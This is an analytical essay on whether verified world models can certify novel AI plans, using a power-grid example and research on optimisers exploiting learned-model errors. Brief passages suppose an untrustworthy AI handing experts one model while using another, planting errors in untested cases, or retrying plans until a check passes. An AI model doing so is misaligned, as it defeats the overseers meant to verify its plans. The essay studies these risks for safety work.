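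Littlewood and Strigini were more pessimistic in 1993. They wrote that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on software. Bridges and aircraft wings are easier to test because engineers can load them well beyond what they will ever carry, and a wing that survives the heavier load will survive the lighter one. A grid run mostly by inverters combines physical equipment with a very large amount of software, so the operator can apply this reasoning more safely to the power lines and transformers than to the control programs.

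### Models that agree on every test

Even perfect predictions throughout the tested range don't single out one model. Suppose two teams predict how far the grid's frequency will drop after a large power station fails, with s as the share of power from inverters. The formulas are invented:

- Model A predicts a drop of 0.2 + 0.4s hertz.
- Model B predicts a drop of 0.2 + 0.4s + 5s^20 hertz. The last term represents inverters disturbing one another.

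At 70%, A predicts a drop of 0.480 hertz and B predicts 0.484. Instruments that read to the nearest hundredth of a hertz would show 0.48 for both, and the difference is smaller at lower shares. At 95%, A predicts a drop of 0.58 hertz and B predicts nearly 2.4. If the grid starts to disconnect customers after a drop of 1 hertz, B predicts a blackout from a plan that A predicts is safe.

More recordings at 70% or below would not help to choose between A and B. Bayes' rule changes the relative credibility of two models only when they give different probabilities to what happened. A and B give practically the same probabilities here, so someone who began by thinking A ten times as plausible as B would still think so after a million clean tests. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. For any finite set of tests, infinitely many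 other formulas fit equally well but make different predictions at 95%.

Scientists usually prefer the simpler formula, often rightly, but their preference comes from experience with other systems or from theory about this one. The passed tests give them no further reason to prefer it. An engineer who understood inverters might have excellent reasons to reject the extra term or to insist on it.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend learning a distribution over theories from the data instead of a single theory, which solves this problem in principle. If the distribution included both A and B, the verifier could detect that the plan fails under B and reject it, or at least report a substantial risk. This is better than choosing A and ignoring B, but it works only if the distribution includes a theory like B and gives it enough weight. They also acknowledge that exact calculations of this sort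 usually require too much computation, and that practical methods are approximations.

Having several teams build simulators independently is another sensible precaution, but agreement between the simulators proves less than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases, or one in a million when n is 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which using separately written versions of the same program improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one team gets a case wrong, another team is more likely to get it wrong too. Teams could plausibly share such mistakes about conditions nobody has observed, since they all work from the same recordings and much the same textbooks.

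### Plans that change what the model learned

A model can also be right about the past and become wrong because someone acts on it. Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). In earlier data, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. Models built on this pattern implied that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern depended on what workers and firms expected. If they realised the government was aiming for higher inflation, they would raise wages and prices in advance, and much of the benefit would disappear. Lucas concluded that a model could forecast well under existing policies and still be useless for judging a new one, because the new policy would change the behaviour that the model's equations described.

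The same thing could happen on a power grid, because customers respond to prices. Suppose the AI's controller makes electricity reliably cheap at two in the afternoon. In the old recordings, people charged their cars and home batteries at many different times. Once people notice the cheap hour, or buy software that schedules charging for it, hundreds of thousands of batteries may start charging within the same minute. The world model's description of demand was accurate until the plan gave people a reason to behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

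The problem can arise even if nobody changes their mind. For example, human controllers might spend twenty years starting a gas-fired power station whenever battery reserves fall below a certain level. The recordings would show many days with low reserves and no blackouts. A model trained only on those recordings might predict that low reserves are harmless, and an AI might then save money by letting reserves run down with no power station on standby. But low reserves were harmless only because the controllers started the station. Held-back recordings would not expose the mistake, because the controllers did the same on those days too.

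Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to work out from these how people will behave. The grid's modellers could similarly represent the gas station and the decision to start it explicitly, instead of learning a link between reserves and blackouts. This is a good reason to prefer models that describe causes, and it fits what Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. For human behaviour, they also suggest listing a set of possible responses and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The operator would then have to ensure the set includes everyone charging at once.

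### What the critics conclude

Several critics of guaranteed safe AI think that problems like these undermine the whole approach. Andrew Dickson, whom Nora Ammann quotes and answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, expects proofs to concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson would find the claims much more reasonable if researchers offered very rough estimates of failure rates and didn't call them guarantees. This seems right about what tests can show for novel plans. The operator can estimate the risk at 95% confidence, but the estimate depends on an assumption about untested conditions, and the 30,000 clean tests cannot bound how wrong that assumption is.

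Zac Hatfield-Dodds stresses in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. His example is genetic material recently discovered in the human gut, which assembles itself into rectangles for reasons nobody really understands. Even a careful model of the gut written shortly before the discovery would have left it out. In a comment on Ammann's post, he also complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood settings to show that the method is feasible, and powerful near-future AI to show that it is important. That complaint has some force here, because the settings where tests can cover a plan well tend to have the fewest novel plans.

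Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal with Dalrymple, replied that every engineering discipline already copes with a complicated world by designing systems that simplify it. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that make a chip very likely to behave as intended. Hatfield-Dodds had ridiculed the idea of proving DNA sequences safe for humans, and Omohundro explained that the proposal was for a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. An approved list is a sound precaution, and much easier to verify than human biology. But it provides safety by excluding anything new, so it can't help an operator whose purpose is to run the grid in a new way.

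The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich makes the most general form of the objection. In a remark that Ammann quotes, he argues that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world, because the proof would need "perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification", an exact account of everything its writers don't know. He considers this impossible. In *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), he describes an open world as one with unknown ways to fail and new kinds of objects and behaviour. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he recommends treating safety as continual redesign, with systems that detect when they have left their intended conditions and are ready to adapt.

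"Perfect" is probably too strong. The operator doesn't need to know the exact risk at 95%, only that it is below one in 10,000, so a loose estimate that errs on the side of caution would do. Ammann similarly notes that a specification can name particular states to avoid in a particular setting and doesn't have to define safety in general. It is easier to predict whether the frequency will drop by more than 1 hertz than whether anything bad will happen. But if something the model leaves out can also push the frequency down, even the narrower prediction requires a limit on how large that effect could be.

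In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues that a powerful AI will consider options people would never think of, and that people cannot foresee all the consequences of its proposals. He therefore doubts that any proposal could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to safely approve before it is carried out. In an older example of his, a person in the tenth century has the complete blueprint of an air conditioner. This person could study every part and still not expect cold air, because nobody at the time knew how pressure affects temperature.

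The gatekeeper partly answers Yudkowsky, since people check a proof and a world model and don't have to understand the plan. But in his example, tenth-century scholars would also write the world model. It would contain nothing about pressure and temperature, so the verifier could correctly prove from it that the machine leaves the room as warm as before. The scholars could test the model on every device they owned and never find the omission. Modern engineers know far more physics, so an error that large in the grid model is unlikely, but a smaller one about how hundreds of thousands of control programs interact is much more plausible.

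### Does every safety strategy have this problem?

Proponents also make a stronger version of their reply that every safety strategy assumes something about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. Ammann adds that, unless researchers find a way to give AI systems the right goals in the first place, it isn't clear that rival approaches need fewer or safer assumptions.

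Ordinary testing also depends on the assumption that the future will be like the past, which is a good answer to anyone who trusts it and rejects world models. A company that tests its AI for six months and then releases it assumes that the next year will be like those six months, and it may never have written that assumption down.

Some assumptions are riskier than others. If the operator keeps the grid at 70%, the decision still assumes that next year will resemble the recorded years. A great deal of evidence supports that assumption, but much less supports the assumption that the equations hold at 95%. Similarly, a safety strategy that limits the damage from a mistake may need weaker assumptions than one that has to predict the outcome correctly. The reply is therefore a defense of world models against less explicit alternatives, but the operator choosing between 70% and 95% still needs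 evidence about 95%.

### Would a dangerous AI show that good models exist?

The other main reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably, as critics fear one could be, would show that accurate models are possible. If this is right, critics cannot say both that the world is too complex to model and that a superhuman AI could reliably take control of it.

The argument is strongest against the claim that the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict well enough. It is a weaker reason to expect a usable model for the gatekeeper, partly because an AI can sometimes carry out a plan without accurate predictions. A cyclist stays upright by making constant small corrections, though few cyclists could predict the path of the wheel for the next minute. An AI could similarly reach its goals by noticing what goes wrong and adjusting. But the gatekeeper needs its predictions before the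 plan starts, so a proof about the next year can't use observations made during the plan. The safety case could include the AI's ability to correct itself, but the model would then have to predict how well those corrections work under the new conditions.

Causing harm also takes less knowledge than preventing it. An AI that wanted to black out the country would need to understand only one weakness in the grid well enough to exploit it, while the operator needs a model that covers every weakness the plan might trigger. The AI's ability to cause a blackout therefore wouldn't show that such a model is close at hand. An AI might also be dangerous because its model is wrong, if people put it in charge of a grid and it confidently does the wrong thing at 95%.

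Even if the AI has an excellent model of the grid, that model might be billions of numbers in a neural network that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that there may be a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and readability when a model has to include human behaviour. The gatekeeper cannot accept the AI's own predictions either, because the point of the scheme is that people don't have to trust the AI that proposes the plan.

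People could ask the AI to write what it knows as equations, and this may become a very useful way to build models. Ammann wants AI systems to help with this but warns against fully automating the work, because mistakes or hidden aims could then enter the world model. Human experts would have to validate what the AI wrote, and for a novel plan they would have the same recordings as before. If the AI gave the experts model A but used model B for its own predictions, every test up to 70% would support model A.

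## Does searching for the best plan pick out the model's errors?

Even an honest AI could propose a dangerous plan, because it compares many plans and picks the one that the world model rates highest. A plan can get a high rating because it is good or because the model overrates it, and an AI that compares more plans comes across more that are overrated. This can happen without any distribution shift. Even if a plan chosen by search leads to the same conditions as a plan drawn at random, the chosen one is more likely to rest on an error.

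### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased. In its simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that amount on average.

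The shortfall grows with the number of options. Suppose the grid operator's AI compares 10,000 controllers, each of which would actually save £100 million a year, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £10 million. Engineers could check hundreds of random controllers beforehand and find the predictions right on average. But the largest of 10,000 such errors averages about 3.9 standard deviations, so the model predicts savings of about £139 million for the top-ranked controller, which saves £100 million like all the others.

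Real options differ in value, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Suppose the controllers' true savings also varied, with a standard deviation of £10 million. The model would then predict savings of about £154 million for the top-ranked controller, which would actually save about £127 million. The search would still have gained £27 million over a random choice, even though the forecast was too high.

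Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In this example, the operator would halve each prediction's distance from the average of £100 million. This requires knowing how large the model's errors are compared with the real differences between controllers, and nobody has measured those errors at 95%.

### From disappointing savings to unsafe plans

An operator can tolerate a plan that saves less than predicted, but not one that causes a blackout. Certifying safety therefore requires knowing whether the search also favours plans that the verifier passed only because the model was wrong. That depends on whether the model's errors about safety tend to occur in plans with high predicted benefit.

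Suppose the verifier passes 10,000 plans, and ten of them would cause a blackout because of something the model leaves out. A plan drawn at random from those that passed has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe.

- If the ten unsafe plans are scattered at random through the ranking by predicted savings, the top-ranked plan is also unsafe with a probability of one in 1,000. The search inflates the forecast but adds no danger.
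- If all ten are among the 20 plans with the highest predicted savings, in random order, the top-ranked plan is unsafe with a probability of one in two. The search has multiplied the risk by 500.

Random testing would hardly distinguish these cases. In either one, an engineer who tested a random 500 of the plans that passed would have about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The search would avoid unsafe plans if they looked expensive, but on a grid they seem more likely to look cheap. Reserves and spare capacity cost money, and a model that leaves out a danger also leaves out the benefit of guarding against it, so the cheapest plan will tend to lack that protection. The search also tends to pick plans with a smaller safety margin. Most passed plans might have a calculated blackout probability far below the limit of one in 10,000, but cheaper plans usually lie closer to it, where a small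 error in the model is enough to put the real probability above the limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related problem, Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They apply it to the safety specification, which may have to be highly accurate if the AI is a strong planner. The world model probably has to be highly accurate too.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such errors. It defines a model as exploitable if the model rates one plan above another that would actually do better. If the AI can vary its plans continuously, for example by adjusting the probability of each action, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all plans correctly or rates them all the same. Restricting the AI to nearly optimal plans doesn't prevent this. The proof covers only worlds with finitely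 many states and actions.

Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an AI can plan before large ones become possible. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most δ, reversals larger than ε are impossible when the planning horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ) steps. With δ at one in a million and ε at 1, that is 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes for a controller that acts every second. The operator couldn't get δ from a test record, because δ has to bound the model's error for every state and action, including the untested ones.

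### What planners do with learned models

Researchers have observed this in model-based reinforcement learning, where an AI learns a model of its surroundings from data and uses it to decide how to act. They call it "model exploitation", which *RENEW* (2026) describes as finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to reach high scores that don't carry over to the real environment. The planner keeps whatever scores best, so it can exploit these errors without any intention to cheat.

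Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how the problem grows with longer search. They combined published world models, which predict the results of actions from camera images, with a common planner, the cross-entropy method. This planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan in a simulator. In a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door into another room. The plan succeeded in 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, but in only 39% after 30 rounds, although the model kept predicting better results for it. When they doubled the rounds to 60, success fell to 28%.

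About 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates in the same round was real after ten rounds, but only 44% was real after 20. So by then, the planner was choosing between candidates mostly based on the model's errors.

The model's predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some plans failed without containing strange actions. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the actions lay outside the range of the training data, yet the planner failed on 16% of the problems it had solved in an earlier round. It had combined familiar actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

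On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the errors to a fault in the data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on validation data looked normal. The planner still found the discrepancy and produced plans with oversized actions. That fault was presumably an accident, but an untrustworthy AI that helps to write a world model could place errors in cases the tests don't cover. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a tampered model can fit validation data as well as before and still mislead whoever relies on it.

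Not every planner does so badly. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual results when an AI swings a jointed pendulum upright, probably because the AI plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated how well its plans would do, by about 2.1 points at a horizon of ten steps and 2.5 at 30. A planner that combined sampling with more directed optimisation showed no sign of exploiting the model more than one that only sampled. These results are reassuring about short plans with frequent corrections, but a proof that covers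 months of operation depends on much longer predictions.

### What the remedies cost

Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on Wall, along with larger searches. The figures are the share of final plans that succeeded in the simulator:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% |
| Three times as many candidates per round | 45% |
| No actions outside the range of the training data | 52% |
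| Stopping after the best round | 56% |
| Penalty where five models disagree | 61% |
| Penalty where actions don't match the predicted results | 76% |
| Model retrained on corrected data | 82% |

Penalties for uncertain predictions go back to two papers about AI systems that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. One of them, *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), subtracts a penalty from the reward for each step, in proportion to the model's estimated error at that step. If the estimate is never smaller than the real error, the penalised score can't exceed what the plan would really achieve. In one experiment, the recordings showed a simulated animal running, and the AI had to make it jump. The best recorded run scored about 1,800 on the new task, planning without the penalty scored about 3,000, and planning with it scored about 4,000. So a mild penalty can leave room for some novelty.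 However, Yu and colleagues estimate the error from the spread that several learned models predict, and they concede that this estimate has no guarantee. On one standard test, the penalty reduced the score from 56 to 24.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use a stricter method in *MOReL*. It treats a situation as known only if it can guarantee that the model is accurate there, and it stops any plan that enters an unknown situation and gives it a large negative reward. They acknowledge that this also rules out situations where the model is right but nobody can show it. Under this rule, the operator would have to reject every plan for 95%. Yu and colleagues' penalty might let one through, but only because a large enough predicted saving can outweigh the uncertainty, and under a limit on blackouts, savings can't make up for uncertainty.

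Both kinds of penalty remain common, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of MOPO to real robots. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a drawback of penalties with an AI choosing between two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the AI has no data on the other. With a strong enough penalty, the AI always plays the familiar machine, even when the other pays far more. Without a penalty, it tries the unfamiliar machine and then settles on the better of the two. The paper's full method also drops the penalty, but cuts off imagined sequences where the models become too uncertain. Across 33 datasets, it did about as well as the leading cautious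 methods, and it set new records on seven. But trying an unfamiliar slot machine risks very little, and the operator can't gather data on blackouts in the same way.

Requiring several models to agree works well when their errors are independent. If four such models rated the 10,000 equally good controllers, averaging their predictions would halve the error of a single model and reduce the overrating of the top-ranked controller from £39 million to about £19 million. Averaging would not reduce errors that all four share. That may be why the penalty for disagreement helped only partly on Wall, where the five models presumably learned from the same faulty data. Requiring agreement also makes novel plans less likely to be chosen, because models tend to disagree most where data are scarce.

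Limiting the search has a more direct drawback. In the example where the controllers' true savings vary, comparing 100 controllers instead of 10,000 reduces the shortfall from £27 million to £18 million, but the real gain over a random choice also falls by £9 million. With a small enough search, the AI may find little that engineers wouldn't have found themselves.

The penalty for mismatched actions is Tian and colleagues' own method. A small neural network infers which actions would have led to the states that the model predicts, and the plan loses points if those actions differ from the planned ones. The method doesn't penalise novelty as such, though it lowered success from 67% to 52% in one combination that had few failures to begin with. It can only catch predictions that don't fit the planned actions. If the grid model consistently left out how inverters disturb one another, the method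 could miss the error because the actions and predicted states could still match.

The remaining option is to retest the chosen plan with a test that played no part in choosing it. The new result is free of the optimiser's curse because the errors that put the plan at the top don't affect it. This also takes few tests. If ten of the 20 top-ranked plans are unsafe, an engineer who tests three of the 20 at random will find an unsafe one about nine times in ten.

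Failures found this way can also improve the model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted a robot's gripper would pick up a cube even when the gripper missed. Retraining on the planners' failures raised success on the hardest tasks from 83% to 89% with that model, and from 67% to 85% with another. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains the model without waiting for failures, using inputs altered to make its predictions as bad as possible.

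A fresh test loses its value if the AI can keep trying plans until one passes, because the test then becomes part of the search. Suppose the test misses an unsafe plan 5% of the time. If the AI tries 20 unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The operator would have to limit the number of attempts or use a new test for each one.

Engineers can test novel plans afresh without making them less novel, as long as they can safely try them first. But only the full grid would reproduce all the conditions for the 95% plan, and testing it there would mean carrying it out.

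## How have learned world models performed outside their data?

Nobody can check a prediction about the 95% grid until a similar grid runs at 95%, but researchers can set up the same situation on a smaller scale. They choose a system whose true behaviour they know, train a model on part of it, confirm that the model predicts that part well, and then test it on the rest. Several groups have done this since 2024 with world models learned from data. Engineers wrote most of the grid model's equations by hand, but any part they fitted to recordings, such as customer demand, could fail in the same ways as a learned model.

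### Good directions from a bad map

In an early experiment of this kind, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 2.9 million shortest taxi routes through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*). Each route was a list of directions such as "north" or "east", and the model never received a map. For pairs of places not in its training data, the model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

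Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each step there was a fixed chance that they would replace the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination. They did the same with two other models, one trained on routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths and one trained on random routes. The figures are the share of trips in which the model still gave a valid route:

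| Chance of a detour at each step | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of trips that long would include at least one detour. About a third of the first model's trips failed, so it appears that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

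The third model probably did better because its data were more varied. It also trained on about 30 times as many routes as the first, but the amount of data probably doesn't explain the result, since the second model trained on about ten times as many as the first and did worst of all. The third model's random routes contained all sorts of wrong turns, so its training data resembled detours. The grid operator's recordings are more like the shortest routes, because skilled controllers have kept the grid running well for years and the recordings contain few of the unusual states a new controller might push it into.

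Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves on it, whereas one trained on computer-generated games still played legally almost every time.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan.

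Standard tests had missed the problem. Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, but a model can score that well without a good map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 on a board 1,000 rows high, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. The grid model could similarly predict each next second almost perfectly and still be wrong about where a long sequence of actions leads.

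### Accurate orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on a new task, whereas the detours had changed only the model's situation. The researchers first used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. For solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

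Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to calculate the gravitational force on a planet. If it had been relying on Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, because the force follows from the two masses and the distance between them. But after training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were nonsensical, and three didn't include distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

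The comparison is slightly unfair because the force on a small planet depends on its mass, which barely affects its orbit. But even with the wrong mass, a model could have predicted a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it for a new task. The experiment doesn't show that the model would mispredict an orbit, but as with the economic models that Lucas criticised, a good forecasting record is little evidence that the model will work for a new use.

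### Faster balls and new arrangements

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested a video model on balls whose sizes and speeds were outside the range in its training data. The simulated videos showed balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. The model received the first three frames of each video and had to generate the rest.

For balls at constant speed, the model's average error in speed was 0.012 within the training range, barely above the 0.010 that the measuring method gave for correct videos. Outside the range it was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range, which for a medium-sized model was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. Larger models were more accurate inside the range but not outside it.

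The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model shown a slow ball moving right occasionally made it reverse direction, presumably because the closest match was a video of a ball moving left. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a red square turned it into a ball. Kang and colleagues saw no exceptions in 1,400 such tests.

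The model handled gaps within its training data better than conditions outside the range of that data. In the collision task, errors stayed small for combinations of speeds surrounded by training data. With a single ball, the model filled narrower gaps in the training speeds correctly, but in a wide gap the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards the speeds in the data.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar objects. They took eight kinds of object, such as balls, bars and jars, and put four at a time into a scene with a red ball. This gave 70 possible combinations, and they kept ten for testing. People judged 67% of the generated videos of new combinations physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. For familiar combinations, the figure was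 2% or 3%. The total number of videos also grew, but Kang and colleagues recommend increasing the variety of combinations rather than just adding more data.

The 67% figure is a reason to doubt that testing a grid model part by part is enough. Those six arrangements already included interactions between every pair of object types, but the model usually failed when four familiar objects came together in a new way.

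Kang and colleagues' models were small by current standards, with at most 456 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Newer video models produce far more convincing scenes, but *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that they pick up regularities such as objects falling without enforcing physical laws. They are also harder to test. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a user's text mentions an apple falling, a correct video may come more from the text than from any grasp of gravity.

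### Storms stronger than any in the records

Weather forecasting allows a similar test with real data, because AI weather models learn from records of past weather and will eventually have to forecast storms stronger than any in those records. For many forecasts, they now beat the traditional models, which calculate the weather from physical equations.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately tested an AI weather model outside its training data. They took the usual training data for NVIDIA's FourCastNet, a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2015, and removed nearly every moment with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger. This removed a quarter of the data. They then trained the model from scratch on the rest and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that were roughly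 Category 5, the strongest class.

The restricted model was about as accurate on ordinary weather as a model trained on all the data. It also matched the full model on weaker cyclones and on the paths of Category 5 storms, but it badly underestimated how strong those storms were. Meteorologists measure a cyclone's strength partly by the air pressure at its centre, where lower means stronger. The pressure in the Category 5 storms fell below 970 hectopascals. The restricted data contained nothing in the tropics below 988, and the restricted model's forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

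In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Nearly all of the full model's 255 forecasts showed Lee reaching Category 5 strength, while every forecast from the restricted model showed only a moderate storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. Sun and colleagues also trained a model on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept. It did about as well as the full model, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the restricted model's failure.

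Some knowledge did carry over between oceans. Sun and colleagues trained one model on data without strong western Pacific storms and another on data without strong North Atlantic storms. Each predicted that the Category 5 storms in the region where its training data had no strong storms would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the first model did about as well as one trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found this encouraging and somewhat surprising, because the input data implicitly indicate where on Earth a storm is.

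The restricted model was also trained on many examples of very low pressure outside the tropics, but these didn't help because a different process produced them. Cyclones there get their energy mainly from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get it from heat released as water vapour condenses.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the restricted model failed mainly because it lacked examples of storms of similar strength. Poor physics doesn't explain the failure very well. In a real tropical cyclone, the winds above the surface layer are nearly in balance with the pressure differences that drive them. This balance broke down near the centre of the storm in both models' forecasts, but the full model still predicted the strong storms fairly well. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that enforcing the balance might not be enough.

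They tested only FourCastNet in this way, because training 25 versions from scratch took so much computation, but they expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness. In a university press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh extends the warning to a range of popular models and says that a model never trained on such an event is "unlikely to predict one reliably". The team proposes using physics-based models to generate rare events for AI models to learn from. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem. In its test, Pangu-Weather, another AI model, beat traditional models on the paths of cyclones overall but did worse on rare, sudden turns.

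More recent models are much better at forecasting storms in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts on 178 cyclones. For storms in 2025, the best AI model, FGN, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the centre's forecasts did in about 90% of the 41 scorable cases. FGN's peak winds were still too weak, but the storms it predicted had a realistic structure, with wind and pressure related as they are in real storms.

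This is good evidence that AI models can forecast dangerous weather, but Chalumeau and colleagues didn't repeat Sun and colleagues' test, because they left strong storms in the training data. They also mention a 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which traditional models did better on record-breaking extremes. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) lists a follow-up by Sun and colleagues on Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. The follow-up's title describes predicting regional extremes by "translocation", which fits their earlier finding, since rain that is unprecedented in Dubai may have precedents elsewhere.

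Chalumeau and colleagues also found that FGN and one of the other models produced storms closer in strength to those in their first training dataset, even after learning from a second, more detailed one. The first dataset was the same reconstruction of past weather that Sun and colleagues used, which understates the strongest winds. Chalumeau and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the early training caused this. If it did, an operator who updates a learned model after each stage of testing can't assume that the new measurements will remove the old bias.

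A model can also produce extreme storms without anybody knowing whether they are right. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would turn it into a storm like Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. They found a storm with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such storms are useful for emergency planning. But no observed storm exists to compare this one with, and this kind of search can find errors in a model as well as real possibilities.

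### Robots in rearranged scenes

The most favourable evidence comes from robots. Google DeepMind wanted to predict how well its robot controllers would perform without testing every one on real equipment. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the company's robotics team describes training Veo 2, a model that generates video, further on recordings of robots. Given a starting image and a series of planned movements, the resulting simulator generates what the robot's four cameras would show. The controller responds to those images with its next movements, and people watch the video to judge whether the robot succeeded.

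The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, using eight versions of the controller and five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones but rose and fell with them.

To test new scenes, the team edited the starting image to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or replace the object the robot had to handle, then built the same scenes on a real table. For the best controller, the simulator correctly predicted that an extra toy would do the least harm, a new background more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Its ranking mistakes were minor. The largest real difference in success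 rate that it put in the wrong order averaged about six percentage points across the kinds of scene.

The simulator also revealed hazards. In one generated video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. When the team set up these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. Testing in simulation succeeded here because it found the hazards without putting a hand or a laptop at risk.

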